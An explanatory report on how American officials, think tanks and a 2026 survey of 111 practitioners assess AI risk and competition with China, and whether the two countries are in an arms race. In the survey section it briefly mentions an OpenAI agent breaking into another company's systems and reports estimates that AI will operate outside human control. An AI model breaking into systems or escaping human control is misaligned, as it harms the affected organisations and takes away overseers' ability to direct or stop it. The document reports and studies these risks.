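# How the Security Community Assesses AI in US-China Relations

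## Who does the assessing and the ideas they use

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its main rival in the field. A loose security community judges what this means for peace and security. It consists of the officials, military officers, intelligence analysts and researchers who work on national security, in and out of government. Their judgements affect which computer chips American firms may sell, how armed forces use software, and whether the two governments talk to each other about accidents.

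American worry about an AI race dates only from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2022, the US government restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose strength convinced many in Washington that the race was close. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at their 2026 summits, beginning in Beijing in May.

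### Washington

The *Annual Threat Assessment*, which U.S. intelligence agencies must by law give Congress, is the closest thing to an official American view. In the March 2026 edition, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) named China the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that earlier editions gave AI less space. In 2024 the agencies focused on fake content and surveillance, and in 2025 on Russia's battlefield use of AI and China's national strategy.

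Other agencies test the technology itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, has the government's largest group of people who can evaluate frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A Commerce analysis put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026). But CAISI cannot license or block a model, and its tests are voluntary. The National Security Agency and the cyber agencies have far more authority but less experience testing models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as a gap between expertise and authority, and finds a similar one in Beijing.

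The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress, which created it in October 2000 to report every year on how trade with China affects national security. *Two Loops*, one of the commission's AI studies, covers how open AI models strengthen Chinese industry. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's trade-law bulletin *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report* describes the commission as generally hardline, so the commission is likely to lean towards tighter controls.

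Much of the detailed work comes from think tanks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University relies heavily on Chinese-language documents. It released a report on thousands of purchasing requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published in 2023 and 2024. A month later it released *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay on military AI. Think tanks also host Track 2 talks, in which non-officials from both countries meet and keep their governments informed. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, the former White House official R. David Edelman gives non-officials part of the credit for the two presidents' 2024 pledge to keep nuclear decisions under human control.

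Some of the funding for this research comes from parties with a stake in its conclusions. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) reports that in 2024 foreign governments gave leading US foreign-policy think tanks more than $25 million, and Pentagon contractors gave them another $7 million. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which publishes heavily on China and AI, received $1.42 million of the contractor money. About 40% of the think tanks disclose no donors, so the true totals are probably higher. Quincy is itself an advocate and used the figures to attack supporters of the war with Iran, but the figures come from the think tanks' own donor lists.

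Philanthropic funders have interests too. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, gave money to CSET and the research organisation RAND, as well as $30 million to OpenAI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces these links and discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder.

AI companies are now part of the security community as well as a subject it studies. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ a head of national security policy, and both heads appeared on the podcast behind Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. Transformer traces the 2022 chip controls to former officials including Tarun Chhabra, who holds the post at Anthropic. Companies tend to take positions that suit the products they sell. Semafor's *US tech firms debate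 curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, were warning about cheaper Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The head of Nvidia, which sells chips, called the same models excellent. AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Washington has few other sources of AI expertise, and national security experts surveyed in 2026 told the Institute for Security and Technology that this leaves it open to regulatory capture, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

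### Beijing

No single Chinese agency is responsible for AI either. According to the Asia Society, the Cyberspace Administration regulates algorithms and online content, while the industry ministry and the planning commission oversee growth. The foreign ministry represents China abroad but lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the others. Two security ministries handle intelligence, policing and cyber threats. The PLA has its own small teams that watch for commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users.

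The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a coalition of existing institutes that represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike CAISI, it has no apparent structure for testing frontier models itself. Some Chinese institutes do run tests. The newsletter AI Safety in China described a 58-page safety report by a think tank under the industry ministry, with security results for coding models. It also observed that experts drove the discussion of extreme risks at China's World Internet Conference, while official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* points out that the Chinese word for "safety" also means "security", so a Chinese paper on AI safety may be as much about protecting the state as about preventing accidents.

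MERICS's *Whispering advice, roaring praises* cites a directory of 1,928 active Chinese think tanks and warns foreigners that their staff bring a political mission to any exchange. Mokry (2025), in *Do China's Foreign Policy Experts Matter?*, found that experts' influence on policy depends on how close their institute is to the party-state and how plainly the leadership signals that it wants advice. From 2015 the party raised the budgets and standing of think tanks. After 2016 it tightened control over universities, and scholars seeking large research grants had to align themselves with official ideology. Mokry advises treating Chinese experts as politically embedded, because one article may be meant to shape policy, repeat the official line and send a message abroad.

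The open record is therefore lopsided. American agencies and institutes publish a great deal and disagree publicly, while the more powerful Chinese bodies disclose little. Much of what English-language readers know about Beijing's thinking comes from American and European researchers reading Chinese documents. A lack of alarm about some danger in those documents is only weak evidence of what PLA planners believe.

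### Competition and risk

All this work deals with two questions, and analysts often answer one when asked the other. The first, technology competition, is about who is ahead and how to stay there. Analysts usually measure the competition by the capability gap, which is how far one country's best models trail the other's, in months or test scores. Risk assessment, the second, covers what harm could occur, by what route, how likely it is and how bad it would be.

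The answers can differ widely. Suppose that in the same month a Chinese company releases a model that cuts the American lead from eight months to four, and both countries' armed forces install faster software for identifying aircraft near Taiwan. On the competition scale, the model is a four-month loss for the United States, while the software doesn't count because it leaves the lead unchanged.

If the model raises the yearly chance of a $50 billion cyberattack by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million a year. If the software raises the yearly chance of an accidental clash costing $500 billion by 0.2 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.002 × $500 billion, or $1 billion a year. Measured by expected harm, the software is twenty times as serious as the model, although it did not count at all as competition.

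This result depends mostly on the assumed probabilities. The two losses would be equal if the chance of the cyberattack in the model were two points higher, and probably no one can estimate such chances to within a factor of twenty. A defender of the competition view could also object that the lead itself changes the odds, because China might be more willing to risk a clash if it were only four months behind. That is a fair point, but it makes the gap one input to a risk estimate, and the analyst then has to estimate how much danger a month of lead removes.

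Official documents mix the two questions. In the 2026 threat assessment, the intelligence agencies write that AI leadership gives the United States a first-mover advantage and that humans must keep control of the machines. The section on AI includes no estimate of how likely any particular harm is. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* summarises the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy as holding that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly, which needs the same evidence as any other claim about risk.

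Analysts who are interested in risk can still be worried about China. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), an overview published in September, presents Daniel Remler's argument that policymakers should stop thinking about a relative race and measure the absolute dangers of Chinese AI systems. Remler's report, CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), opens by calling those systems a serious and growing threat.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

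Intelligence analysts traditionally break a threat into capability (what an adversary could do) and intent (what it means to do). In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer defined perceived threat as estimated capability multiplied by estimated intent. If either is zero, there is no perceived threat. The United States does not worry about Britain's nuclear missiles, for example, because it sees no intent to use them against it. *Intelligence Agencies’ Threat Assessment on Terrorism-Based Threats* treats the pair as the foundation of the field but finds it insufficient for terrorist groups, using the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a test.

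Security practitioners often add opportunity, an opening that the adversary can use. A Chinese state hacking group might have an AI model that finds software flaws (capability) and orders to disable a power grid (intent), but it still needs a grid that runs unrepaired software. A utility that installs the repair removes the opportunity, even though the group's capability and intent are unchanged. A SecurityWeek column on cyber intelligence argues that opportunity is the part of a threat that the defender controls.

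With AI, capability is the easiest of these to observe, because companies publish models and test scores. Analysts have to infer intent, and they are constantly tempted to infer it from capability. The PLA purchasing requests that CSET studied are useful evidence of what the PLA wants, but they do not show that a contractor delivered it or that it works. Multiplying by intent would also give a threat of zero for an accident, or for a loss of control in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, because neither involves hostile intent. For such dangers, the analyst has to go back to asking how the harm could happen and how likely it is.

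### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind. In the standard example, one country builds a missile defence system to protect its cities. Its rival can observe the system but not the motive behind it, and sees that a country with such a defence could strike first and survive the retaliation. The rival therefore builds more missiles. The first country takes these as proof that it needed the system, and expands it. Both have spent more without becoming safer, even though neither wanted a war.

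US intelligence agencies apply this reasoning to American programmes. In the 2026 assessment, they judge that Chinese officials probably fear Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, will make Washington quicker to use force in a crisis. They also expect tougher American satellite networks to pose a security dilemma for competitors and probably push them towards new weapons.

AI makes the problem harder partly because outsiders can count missiles but cannot easily see what a piece of software does or who is using it. The Asia Society describes how each side misreads the other. When Chinese researchers say they need access to a model to judge its safety, Washington may interpret this as a demand for American technology. Beijing sees American laboratories as joining the national-security state when they work closely with their government on testing.

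An important objection to the security dilemma is that it assumes both states mainly want to be safe. If one of them wants to coerce its neighbours, its rival is right to see it as a threat, and restraint may only invite more pressure. In *Red Lines*, Remler writes that the Chinese Communist Party treats AI systems as instruments of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. A reader who accepts that will attribute Chinese behaviour more to strategy and less to misunderstanding. Choosing between these two readings requires judging China's intent, where the evidence is thinnest.

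### Where AI enters the relationship

AI affects US-China relations in several areas, and a concern that is sound in one may be weak in another. The table draws on the Brookings essays and a Brookings podcast discussion, *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026).

| Part of the relationship | What AI changes | A harm to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and chips | Advanced chips supply compute, the processing power that trains and runs models | Controls slow Chinese laboratories now but speed up China's own chip industry |
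| Military balance | Faster analysis of imagery, management of battles, swarms of drones | One side comes to believe that it could win quickly |
| Crisis stability | Less time to decide and to talk | An error over a downed aircraft grows into a war |
| Cyber operations | Faster discovery of software flaws, for attackers and defenders | Disruption of power, water or hospitals |
| Information | Cheap and convincing fake text, images and video | Interference in elections |
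| Dependence on foreign technology | Firms and allies build on American closed models or cheap Chinese open ones | A supplier cuts off access, or a model carries hidden weaknesses |
| Dangers shared by both | Powerful tools reach terrorists and other third parties | A biological attack, or loss of control |

A single policy can help in one row and hurt in another. Kyle Chan, a Brookings specialist on Chinese technology, argues in the podcast that the chip controls hold back Chinese AI training in the near term but also push China to build a supply chain that no foreign government could cut off.

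### When a concern is overstated

A concern is overstated when its claimed likelihood, speed or size goes beyond the evidence, but it may still be partly right. For example, someone who predicts that an AI cyberattack will cripple the power grid within a year may have the date wrong even though the grid is vulnerable. It would then be useful to fix the vulnerability as well as correct the date.

The absence of a feared event proves little about whether a warning was right, because a danger with a 10% chance each year does not occur in nine years out of ten, and a good warning may have prevented it. A claim can also be true even if the people making it have a motive to do so. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature, cites critics who say that the cold-war story exaggerates China's AI capabilities and promotes commercial interests. The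 story could promote those interests without exaggerating the capabilities, so each criticism needs its own evidence.

Still, knowing assessors' incentives helps a reader decide which claims to check hardest, and many of those incentives reward alarm. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. According to the same account, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a giant project to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while contractors were warning Congress about Chinese spending. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that by May 2026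 China had become an argument against almost any domestic attempt to slow the industry. Analysts also have a reason to err toward alarm, because they are more likely to face an inquiry for missing an attack than for predicting one that never comes.

Officials also have other incentives to stay silent. Intelligence chiefs discussed AI-made disinformation at length before Congress in 2024. Defense One found almost nothing about it in the 2026 threat assessment or hearing, after the administration and its party had dismantled much of the government's work against it. According to the Asia Society, the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days over past employment at Anthropic. In June 2026, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publishing its model evaluations. Hawks have also criticised the assessments. A review in The National Interest (2026) praised the threat assessment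 but faulted it for hedging on current cyber operations and on the most likely form of a Taiwan crisis.

The same official can exaggerate China's military AI and be complacent about the risks of America's. Someone seeking money for military AI has reason to describe China's systems as formidable and American systems as safe enough to field, and may believe both claims.

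## A 2026 survey of 111 US national security practitioners

Official assessments and think-tank papers pass through superiors, editors and funders before the public reads them. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, put about 70 questions to 111 practitioners in confidence to find out what they themselves believe. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) published the answers in September in *AI and the Future of National Security*, and knew of no earlier public survey of this group.

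### Who answered and who paid

IST wrote the questions between January and March 2026, with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute. It sent 350 invitations through professional contacts, asked participants to suggest others, and kept the survey open from 30 April to 15 July. Most people answered online, which took 30 to 50 minutes, and 16 answered in an interview. IST offered each of them $150.

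Of the 111 people who finished the survey, 87% were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries and retired generals. Among those with government experience, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President and 21% in the intelligence agencies. Of all respondents, 55% named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The published list of specialisms has no entry for China, so it is unclear how many respondents know the country well.

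The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded the survey and partnered on it with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, but the partners had settled the broad agenda early. In *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), published three months before work on the questionnaire began, IST already listed catastrophic loss of control and policymakers' appetite for risk among the topics.

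### What respondents feared

Respondents ranked the top three threats from AI to US national security, and 72% included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second with 51%. Security flaws in AI systems and the gradual handover of human decisions to machines tied at 39%. An adversary could be China, Russia or a terrorist group, so the 72% does not measure fear of China specifically.

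Respondents worried much less about AI inferring sensitive information from open sources. Although 87% agreed that it can do this, only 6% ranked it among their top three threats, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). About half (51%) rated information warfare a high or critical threat to national leaders' decisions, and 8% rated it a low one. The scenario that most worried them (60%) was AI that runs influence campaigns by itself and adapts them faster than anyone can respond.

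In the military questions, 62% of respondents named AI speeding up operations beyond commanders' control as one of their top three fears. Weapons that kill without human authorisation came second. Respondents were also enthusiastic about some military uses, especially cyber defence (73%) and intelligence analysis (61%), and only 2% saw no significant opportunity.

Smaller groups answered the specialist questions, including 42 people who took the cyber section. Of these, 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for defenders, but 57% thought attackers would benefit more in the near term. Their clearest worry was AI that finds and exploits software flaws, which 90% rated a high or critical risk. In written answers, most expected faster attacks on old weaknesses, particularly at water utilities and rural power companies, rather than new kinds of attack. Nobody was highly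 confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that exceeded its limits in cyberspace, while 28% were somewhat confident and 48% said it depended entirely on how the system was built.

Only 25 people, mostly weapons specialists, answered the section on biology and chemistry. Of these, 33% said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development, and another 37% expected it to do so within two to three years, for a total of 70%, or about 17 people. At the launch event, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the shares as 70% for "already" and 33% for the next two to three years, which add up to 103%. The error more than doubles the share who think AI already increases the risk, and Mauro (2026) reprinted it in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*.

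Hopkins also said that people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience agree much less about the risk than these respondents did. Some respondents accepted that AI can design pathogens but thought that growing, storing and spreading one was harder. They also disagreed about whether small groups or state programmes were the main threat. Chemical weapons caused less concern, with 41% of respondents very or extremely worried that AI would make their dual-use problems worse, compared with 64% for biology.

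Of the 42 respondents who answered the nuclear section, half were concerned about putting AI into nuclear command systems and 21% were positive. They feared an accident more than a deliberate attack. Sixty-two percent ranked erroneous machine recommendations among their top three concerns, and the same share included automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

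The whole sample chose from a list of possible red lines, meaning uses of AI that should be off limits. Support was strongest for the two nuclear items:

| Proposed red line | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| No AI starting military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
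| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of an operation | 65% |
| No lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Lethal autonomous weapons ranked second among the military fears, yet 44% of respondents did not choose a ban on them. Many practitioners evidently worry about these weapons without wanting to ban them.

### When they expect AGI

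The median best guess for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which IST described as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032. Four in five respondents expected it by 2035. The median date for the advance from AGI to superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents said it would never happen. Others rejected the concept of AGI as a basis for policy. Several suspected companies of defining it to suit themselves and attract investment.

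Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Their estimates of the likelihood that AI would be operating outside human control within ten years varied widely. The median was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

The Institute for Security and Technology misstated this result in its publicity. It wrote in its press release that 33% of respondents expected a loss of control, but 33% was the median probability that respondents gave. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" it would happen. A one-in-three chance is a serious worry, but the typical respondent thought a loss of control less likely than not.

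### Estimated and acceptable risk

The survey's central comparison comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and then decide whether to go ahead. IST wanted similar numbers for AI, so it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. It also asked how large a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate to lead the world in AI and gain the wealth and strategic advantage that would follow. Respondents chose a range of probabilities for each question, and IST compared each person's two ranges.

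Whether someone's estimate of the risk exceeds the risk they would accept depends as much on their tolerance as on the estimate. Suppose a retired general puts the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 5% but would accept less than 1%. The general's estimate is above the acceptable level. A diplomat who puts the chance at 10% but would accept 20% is below it, despite thinking a catastrophe at least twice as likely as the general does.

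Respondents differed widely on how likely a catastrophe is and how much risk of one they would accept. About a quarter (26%) put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, while a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. The highest risk of catastrophe they would accept was below 1% for 35% of respondents and 20% or more for 12%, while 24% were too uncertain to name a figure.

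Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% put it in the same range and 39% put it in a lower one. So 61% put the risk at or above their own limit.

That is about 34 people, or 31% of the full sample. The report overstates the result in places. One chart heading refers to "most experts" placing the risk above their threshold, but only 45% of those who answered both questions did so. The 16% who chose the same range for both are hard to classify, because someone who chose 1% to 5% twice might have meant a risk of 4% and a threshold of 2%, or the reverse.

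A deeper problem is that the two questions are about different things. The estimate covers any AI catastrophe, whoever causes it, while the limit concerns the risk accepted in pursuing AI leadership. A respondent who expects most of the danger to come from Chinese developers could put the risk above the limit and still want the United States to speed up. Anyone whose estimate exceeds their limit does seem committed to changing something about the present course, but the survey doesn't show whether that change would be more restraint or a faster race.

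### China, leadership and arms control

Few of the published results mention China directly. In the main one, 54% of respondents said AI would increase the risk of escalation between the US and China, 7% said it would reduce the risk, and 27% were uncertain. The remaining 12% chose "other" and mostly wrote that the effect depended on factors such as how each side used AI and which had the advantage.

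This majority view concerns only the direction of AI's effect. Someone who thinks AI will raise the yearly chance of a war from 1% to 1.1% would give the same answer as someone who thinks AI will triple it. The question also did not cover how the escalation would happen. When IST asked more generally how AI would reshape conflict, the largest group (32%) was unsure. Another 23% expected new great-power conflict, 19% expected more frequent regional conflicts, and 15% expected no significant change.

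The fear that an adversary's AI would erode US technological superiority ranked third among respondents' military concerns. The published results don't show who respondents think leads in AI or by how much. The report also discusses China's narrowing gap with the US and an alleged exchange of Russian combat data for Chinese AI, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took that material from other publications rather than the survey.

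Respondents disagreed about priorities in their written answers. Some wanted to concentrate on winning the competition, while others would move resources into arms control even if that meant less raw capability. One thought the decisive contest might be over which models third countries adopt for their governments, armed forces and businesses, and that the US-China race at the frontier was a distraction.

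Respondents supported international agreements on AI more than they trusted them to work. A majority (61%) wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. Their top diplomatic concern was the lack of international norms for military AI. Yet they rated international coordination the least effective way to prevent an AI catastrophe, with 44% expressing confidence in it, compared with 79% for testing and evaluating models (74% elsewhere in the report). Respondents could support arms control and still doubt coordination, since an agreement can be worth seeking even if it will probably fail. In the nuclear section, 72% backed confidence-building measures for AI, which are voluntary steps that lower the risk of misunderstanding between rivals.

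The published results don't show what share of respondents supported or opposed talks with Beijing. At the launch, FLI's Hamza Chaudhry urged the two governments to discuss biological, cyber and nuclear uses of AI in detail, but that was the funder's recommendation, not a survey finding.

Respondents were asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety: 38% chose a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Only 2% would strongly prioritise speed, compared with 12% for safety. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which warns that moving too slowly is the greater risk, therefore favours speed more than the typical respondent does. But safety led speed by only three percentage points, so practitioners are not a cautious bloc held back by their political leaders.

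### How far to trust the answers

In a foreword, IST's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired general Jack Shanahan write that the community has "largely gotten right" its verdict. The survey is good evidence of what experienced officials believe, which matters because they write threat assessments and advise on policy, but it can't establish that their verdict is right. Determining whether AI has made biological weapons easier to build requires laboratory tests and investigations.

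Experience in national security doesn't guarantee good estimates. *The Elusive Consensus* (Lin and Ralston, 2026) cites research by Jeffrey Friedman on the overconfidence of national security officials. When participants gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time. Some of IST's respondents said their colleagues overestimate AI in certain areas and underestimate it in others.

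The sample is also small. If IST had drawn its 111 people at random, the 54% on escalation would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The margin would be about 13 points for the 61% at or above their own limit, and about 20 for the biology section. But IST picked people through its own networks, and it acknowledges that the sample probably overrepresents people who already see AI as an important policy issue. If, say, 40% of the 239 invited people who didn't complete the survey expect AI to raise the risk of escalation, the share among all 350 would be about 45%, less than a majority.

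IST also cautions that everyone saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour the early ones, and that people in interviews may have given more respectable answers than they would have online. The survey opened just after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and closed just before news that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems. Tkeshelashvili was sure that the later incidents would have influenced the results.

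### A larger survey about China

Lin and Ralston's own study is a useful check on whether survey results depend on who is asked. They surveyed 1,270 American foreign policy experts and 1,931 members of the public in December 2022, but published the results only in March 2026. The experts included think-tank researchers, academics and 255 people who had held fairly senior posts under Presidents George W. Bush, Obama or Trump (in his first term). Each respondent rated, from 0 to 6, how much the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad, threatened US interests.

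The policymakers scored it 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than each of the other groups, whose averages were close to neutral. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in every group, by 0.28 points among the public and 1.05 among policymakers. Security specialists saw more threat than other experts, by about half a point in think tanks, while East Asia specialists saw 0.3 to 0.4 points less. Lin and Ralston conclude that the American consensus on China has always been overstated.

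Respondents also read one of several versions of a remark by China's foreign minister, to test whether Chinese statements could reassure anyone. A version in which China waived or restructured African debts lowered the threat rating among think-tank researchers by half a point. An appeal to fairness, which compared Chinese investment with American investment, raised the rating by about 0.23 points among policymakers and the public, and no version reassured the policymakers.

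The study measured attitudes to a port-building programme in 2022, which may be a poor guide to attitudes towards Chinese AI in 2026. But it suggests how IST's sample could lean. Former and serving officials make up 87% of IST's respondents, and IST did not publish its results by party or by knowledge of East Asia. A sample with more academics or China specialists might well have been less worried about escalation. Lin and Ralston acknowledge, though, that policymakers may be right about the threat.

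### Chinese opinion

There appears to be no public Chinese survey of security practitioners on AI. The nearest is a survey of students, some of whom may become officials. For *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students in April 2024 at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious. Some 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. The version of *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum reports that about 61% thought AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

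Surveys of the wider Chinese public cover security in general. *Threat and Opportunity* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) found that 73% of respondents saw the United States as a threat to China's national security, mainly because of Taiwan and trade. In the *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), a survey by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, respondents believed that Washington was trying to contain China, but they still supported trade with the United States.

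Chinese experts do write about the dangers of AI. An essay in a June 2026 collection from the same Center for International Security and Strategy argues that instability from AI-enabled hacking or biological research can spread across borders, and that the two governments should hold high-level talks on AI safety. The essay doesn't show how many Chinese officials agree, and Mokry's warning about politically embedded experts applies to it.

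A paired survey of the two countries is possible, at least in principle. In *U.S.-China Security Perceptions Survey*, American and Chinese researchers examined the security attitudes of the public and elites in both countries (Swaine, Odell and colleagues, 2013).

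## The claim that the two countries are in an AI arms race

Most respondents to the IST survey wanted arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and several senior American officials already speak of an AI arms race with China as a fact. Hardly anyone disputes that the two countries compete in AI, but there is disagreement about whether the competition resembles past build-ups of battleships, bombers and missiles, in which each side armed because the other did.

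### From a commission to a slogan

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in its defence bill for 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. Some commissioners, including Safra Catz of Oracle and Andrew Jassy of Amazon's cloud business, ran companies that sell computing to the government.

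NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) said that the United States was in a strategic competition with AI at its centre, and could lose its place as the main base for AI research within a decade. China's spending on research of all kinds had grown thirtyfold between 1991 and 2015, and one study projected that Chinese researchers would overtake Americans in the most-cited 1% of papers by 2025. But the report also counted twice as many AI start-ups in the United States as in its nearest competitor, and said that China's advantage in data might be overstated.

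At the launch, Schmidt said that China led in facial recognition surveillance and financial technology but not overall. Work said that the commission had tried to avoid a scorecard, according to FedScoop's *China's lead on some aspects of AI doesn't mean it's ahead 'overall'*. Federal News Network nevertheless introduced the findings as news of an "international arms race".

The NSCAI's final report of March 2021 was more alarmed in tone. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and wrote that the United States must win. The chapter *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* was more careful, saying that the leading indexes generally still put the United States ahead, but that the gap was closing quickly and China had a reasonable chance of overtaking it within the decade. Halfway through that decade,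 US officials still considered China to be behind.

The commission's main recommendations were about money and organisation. It wanted $40 billion for federal AI research and perhaps $35 billion for American chip factories, and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending overall. Annual AI research spending would double repeatedly until it reached $32 billion in 2026, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. A new council under the vice president would run technology strategy, and the armed forces and intelligence agencies would be "AI-ready" by 2025. The commission also advised against cutting all research and trade ties with China. Its proposal for a regular high-level dialogue between the two countries on AI and other new technologies fits badly with the idea of an all-out race.

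US officials became blunter under the second Trump administration. Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes the United States as publicly committed since then to winning what it characterises as an economic and technological race. In a clip that Brookings played in its June 2026 podcast, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum described the race in military terms: "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in another clip that China was trailing substantially.

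### How well AI fits the definition

In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up of weapons by two states or alliances, driven by conflicting aims or mutual fear. Scholars still argue about the details, but most look for rivals that are building up weapons unusually fast and in response to each other. Without that response, two countries may just be rearming at the same time for their own reasons.

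The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson modeled this reaction mathematically in the 1930s, and a simplified version of his model shows why the strength of the reaction matters. Suppose one country adds $10 billion to its arms budget, and each country then responds to the other's increase with one half as large. The increases are $10 billion, $5 billion, $2.5 billion and so on, and their total never exceeds $20 billion. If each increase is instead 20% larger than the one before, the build-up continues until one country runs out of money.

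An arms race can also be a sensible response to a dangerous rival. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* explains that the political scientist Charles Glaser uses the term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that poorly matches a state's security environment. So showing that an arms race exists doesn't settle whether a country should take part in it.

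The two governments are rivals, but private companies build most of the AI systems, and the American ones are also racing each other. When one of them buys more chips to stay ahead of another, it is responding to a domestic competitor rather than to the Chinese military. Ferguson (2026), a Hoover Institution historian, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

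The goal of the race is less clear than it was with missiles. American laboratories talk mostly about AGI, while the Chinese government concentrates on using AI across the economy. The two militaries' aims are more alike. Both want faster analysis, drone swarms and decision-support software, which sorts information or suggests actions but leaves the decision to a person.

The arms race comparison is weakest on military spending. In an interview with the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at CNAS, called the contest an "adoption competition" and put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget. With a budget of about $1 trillion, that is about $10 billion. The Bulletin puts the cost of the atomic bomb project at 0.4% of the American economy in 1944, which would be about $120 billion a year today. China publishes no figure for military AI, but CSET estimated from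 purchasing contracts in 2021 that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year, also a small share of its budget.

Commercial spending looks much more like a race. Kyle Chan told the Brookings podcast that American technology companies might spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing in the following year. Counting only defence budgets may miss much of the build-up, because armed forces can buy or adapt what companies have already paid for. But most of those data centres serve office workers and programmers, and if they counted as armaments, nearly any industrial boom would count as an arms race.

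There is some evidence that the two countries are reacting to each other. The commission justified its proposals partly by pointing to China's 2017 plan, and it reported that China had set up military AI institutes resembling DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The clearest case is in industry, where American limits on chip sales gave Beijing a stronger reason to build its own chips. R. David Edelman, the former White House official, asked on the podcast whether American restrictions and rhetoric had strengthened the economic nationalists in Beijing, and thought the answer might never be known. Nobody has published comparable evidence that a particular Chinese AI weapon led to a particular American one, or the reverse.

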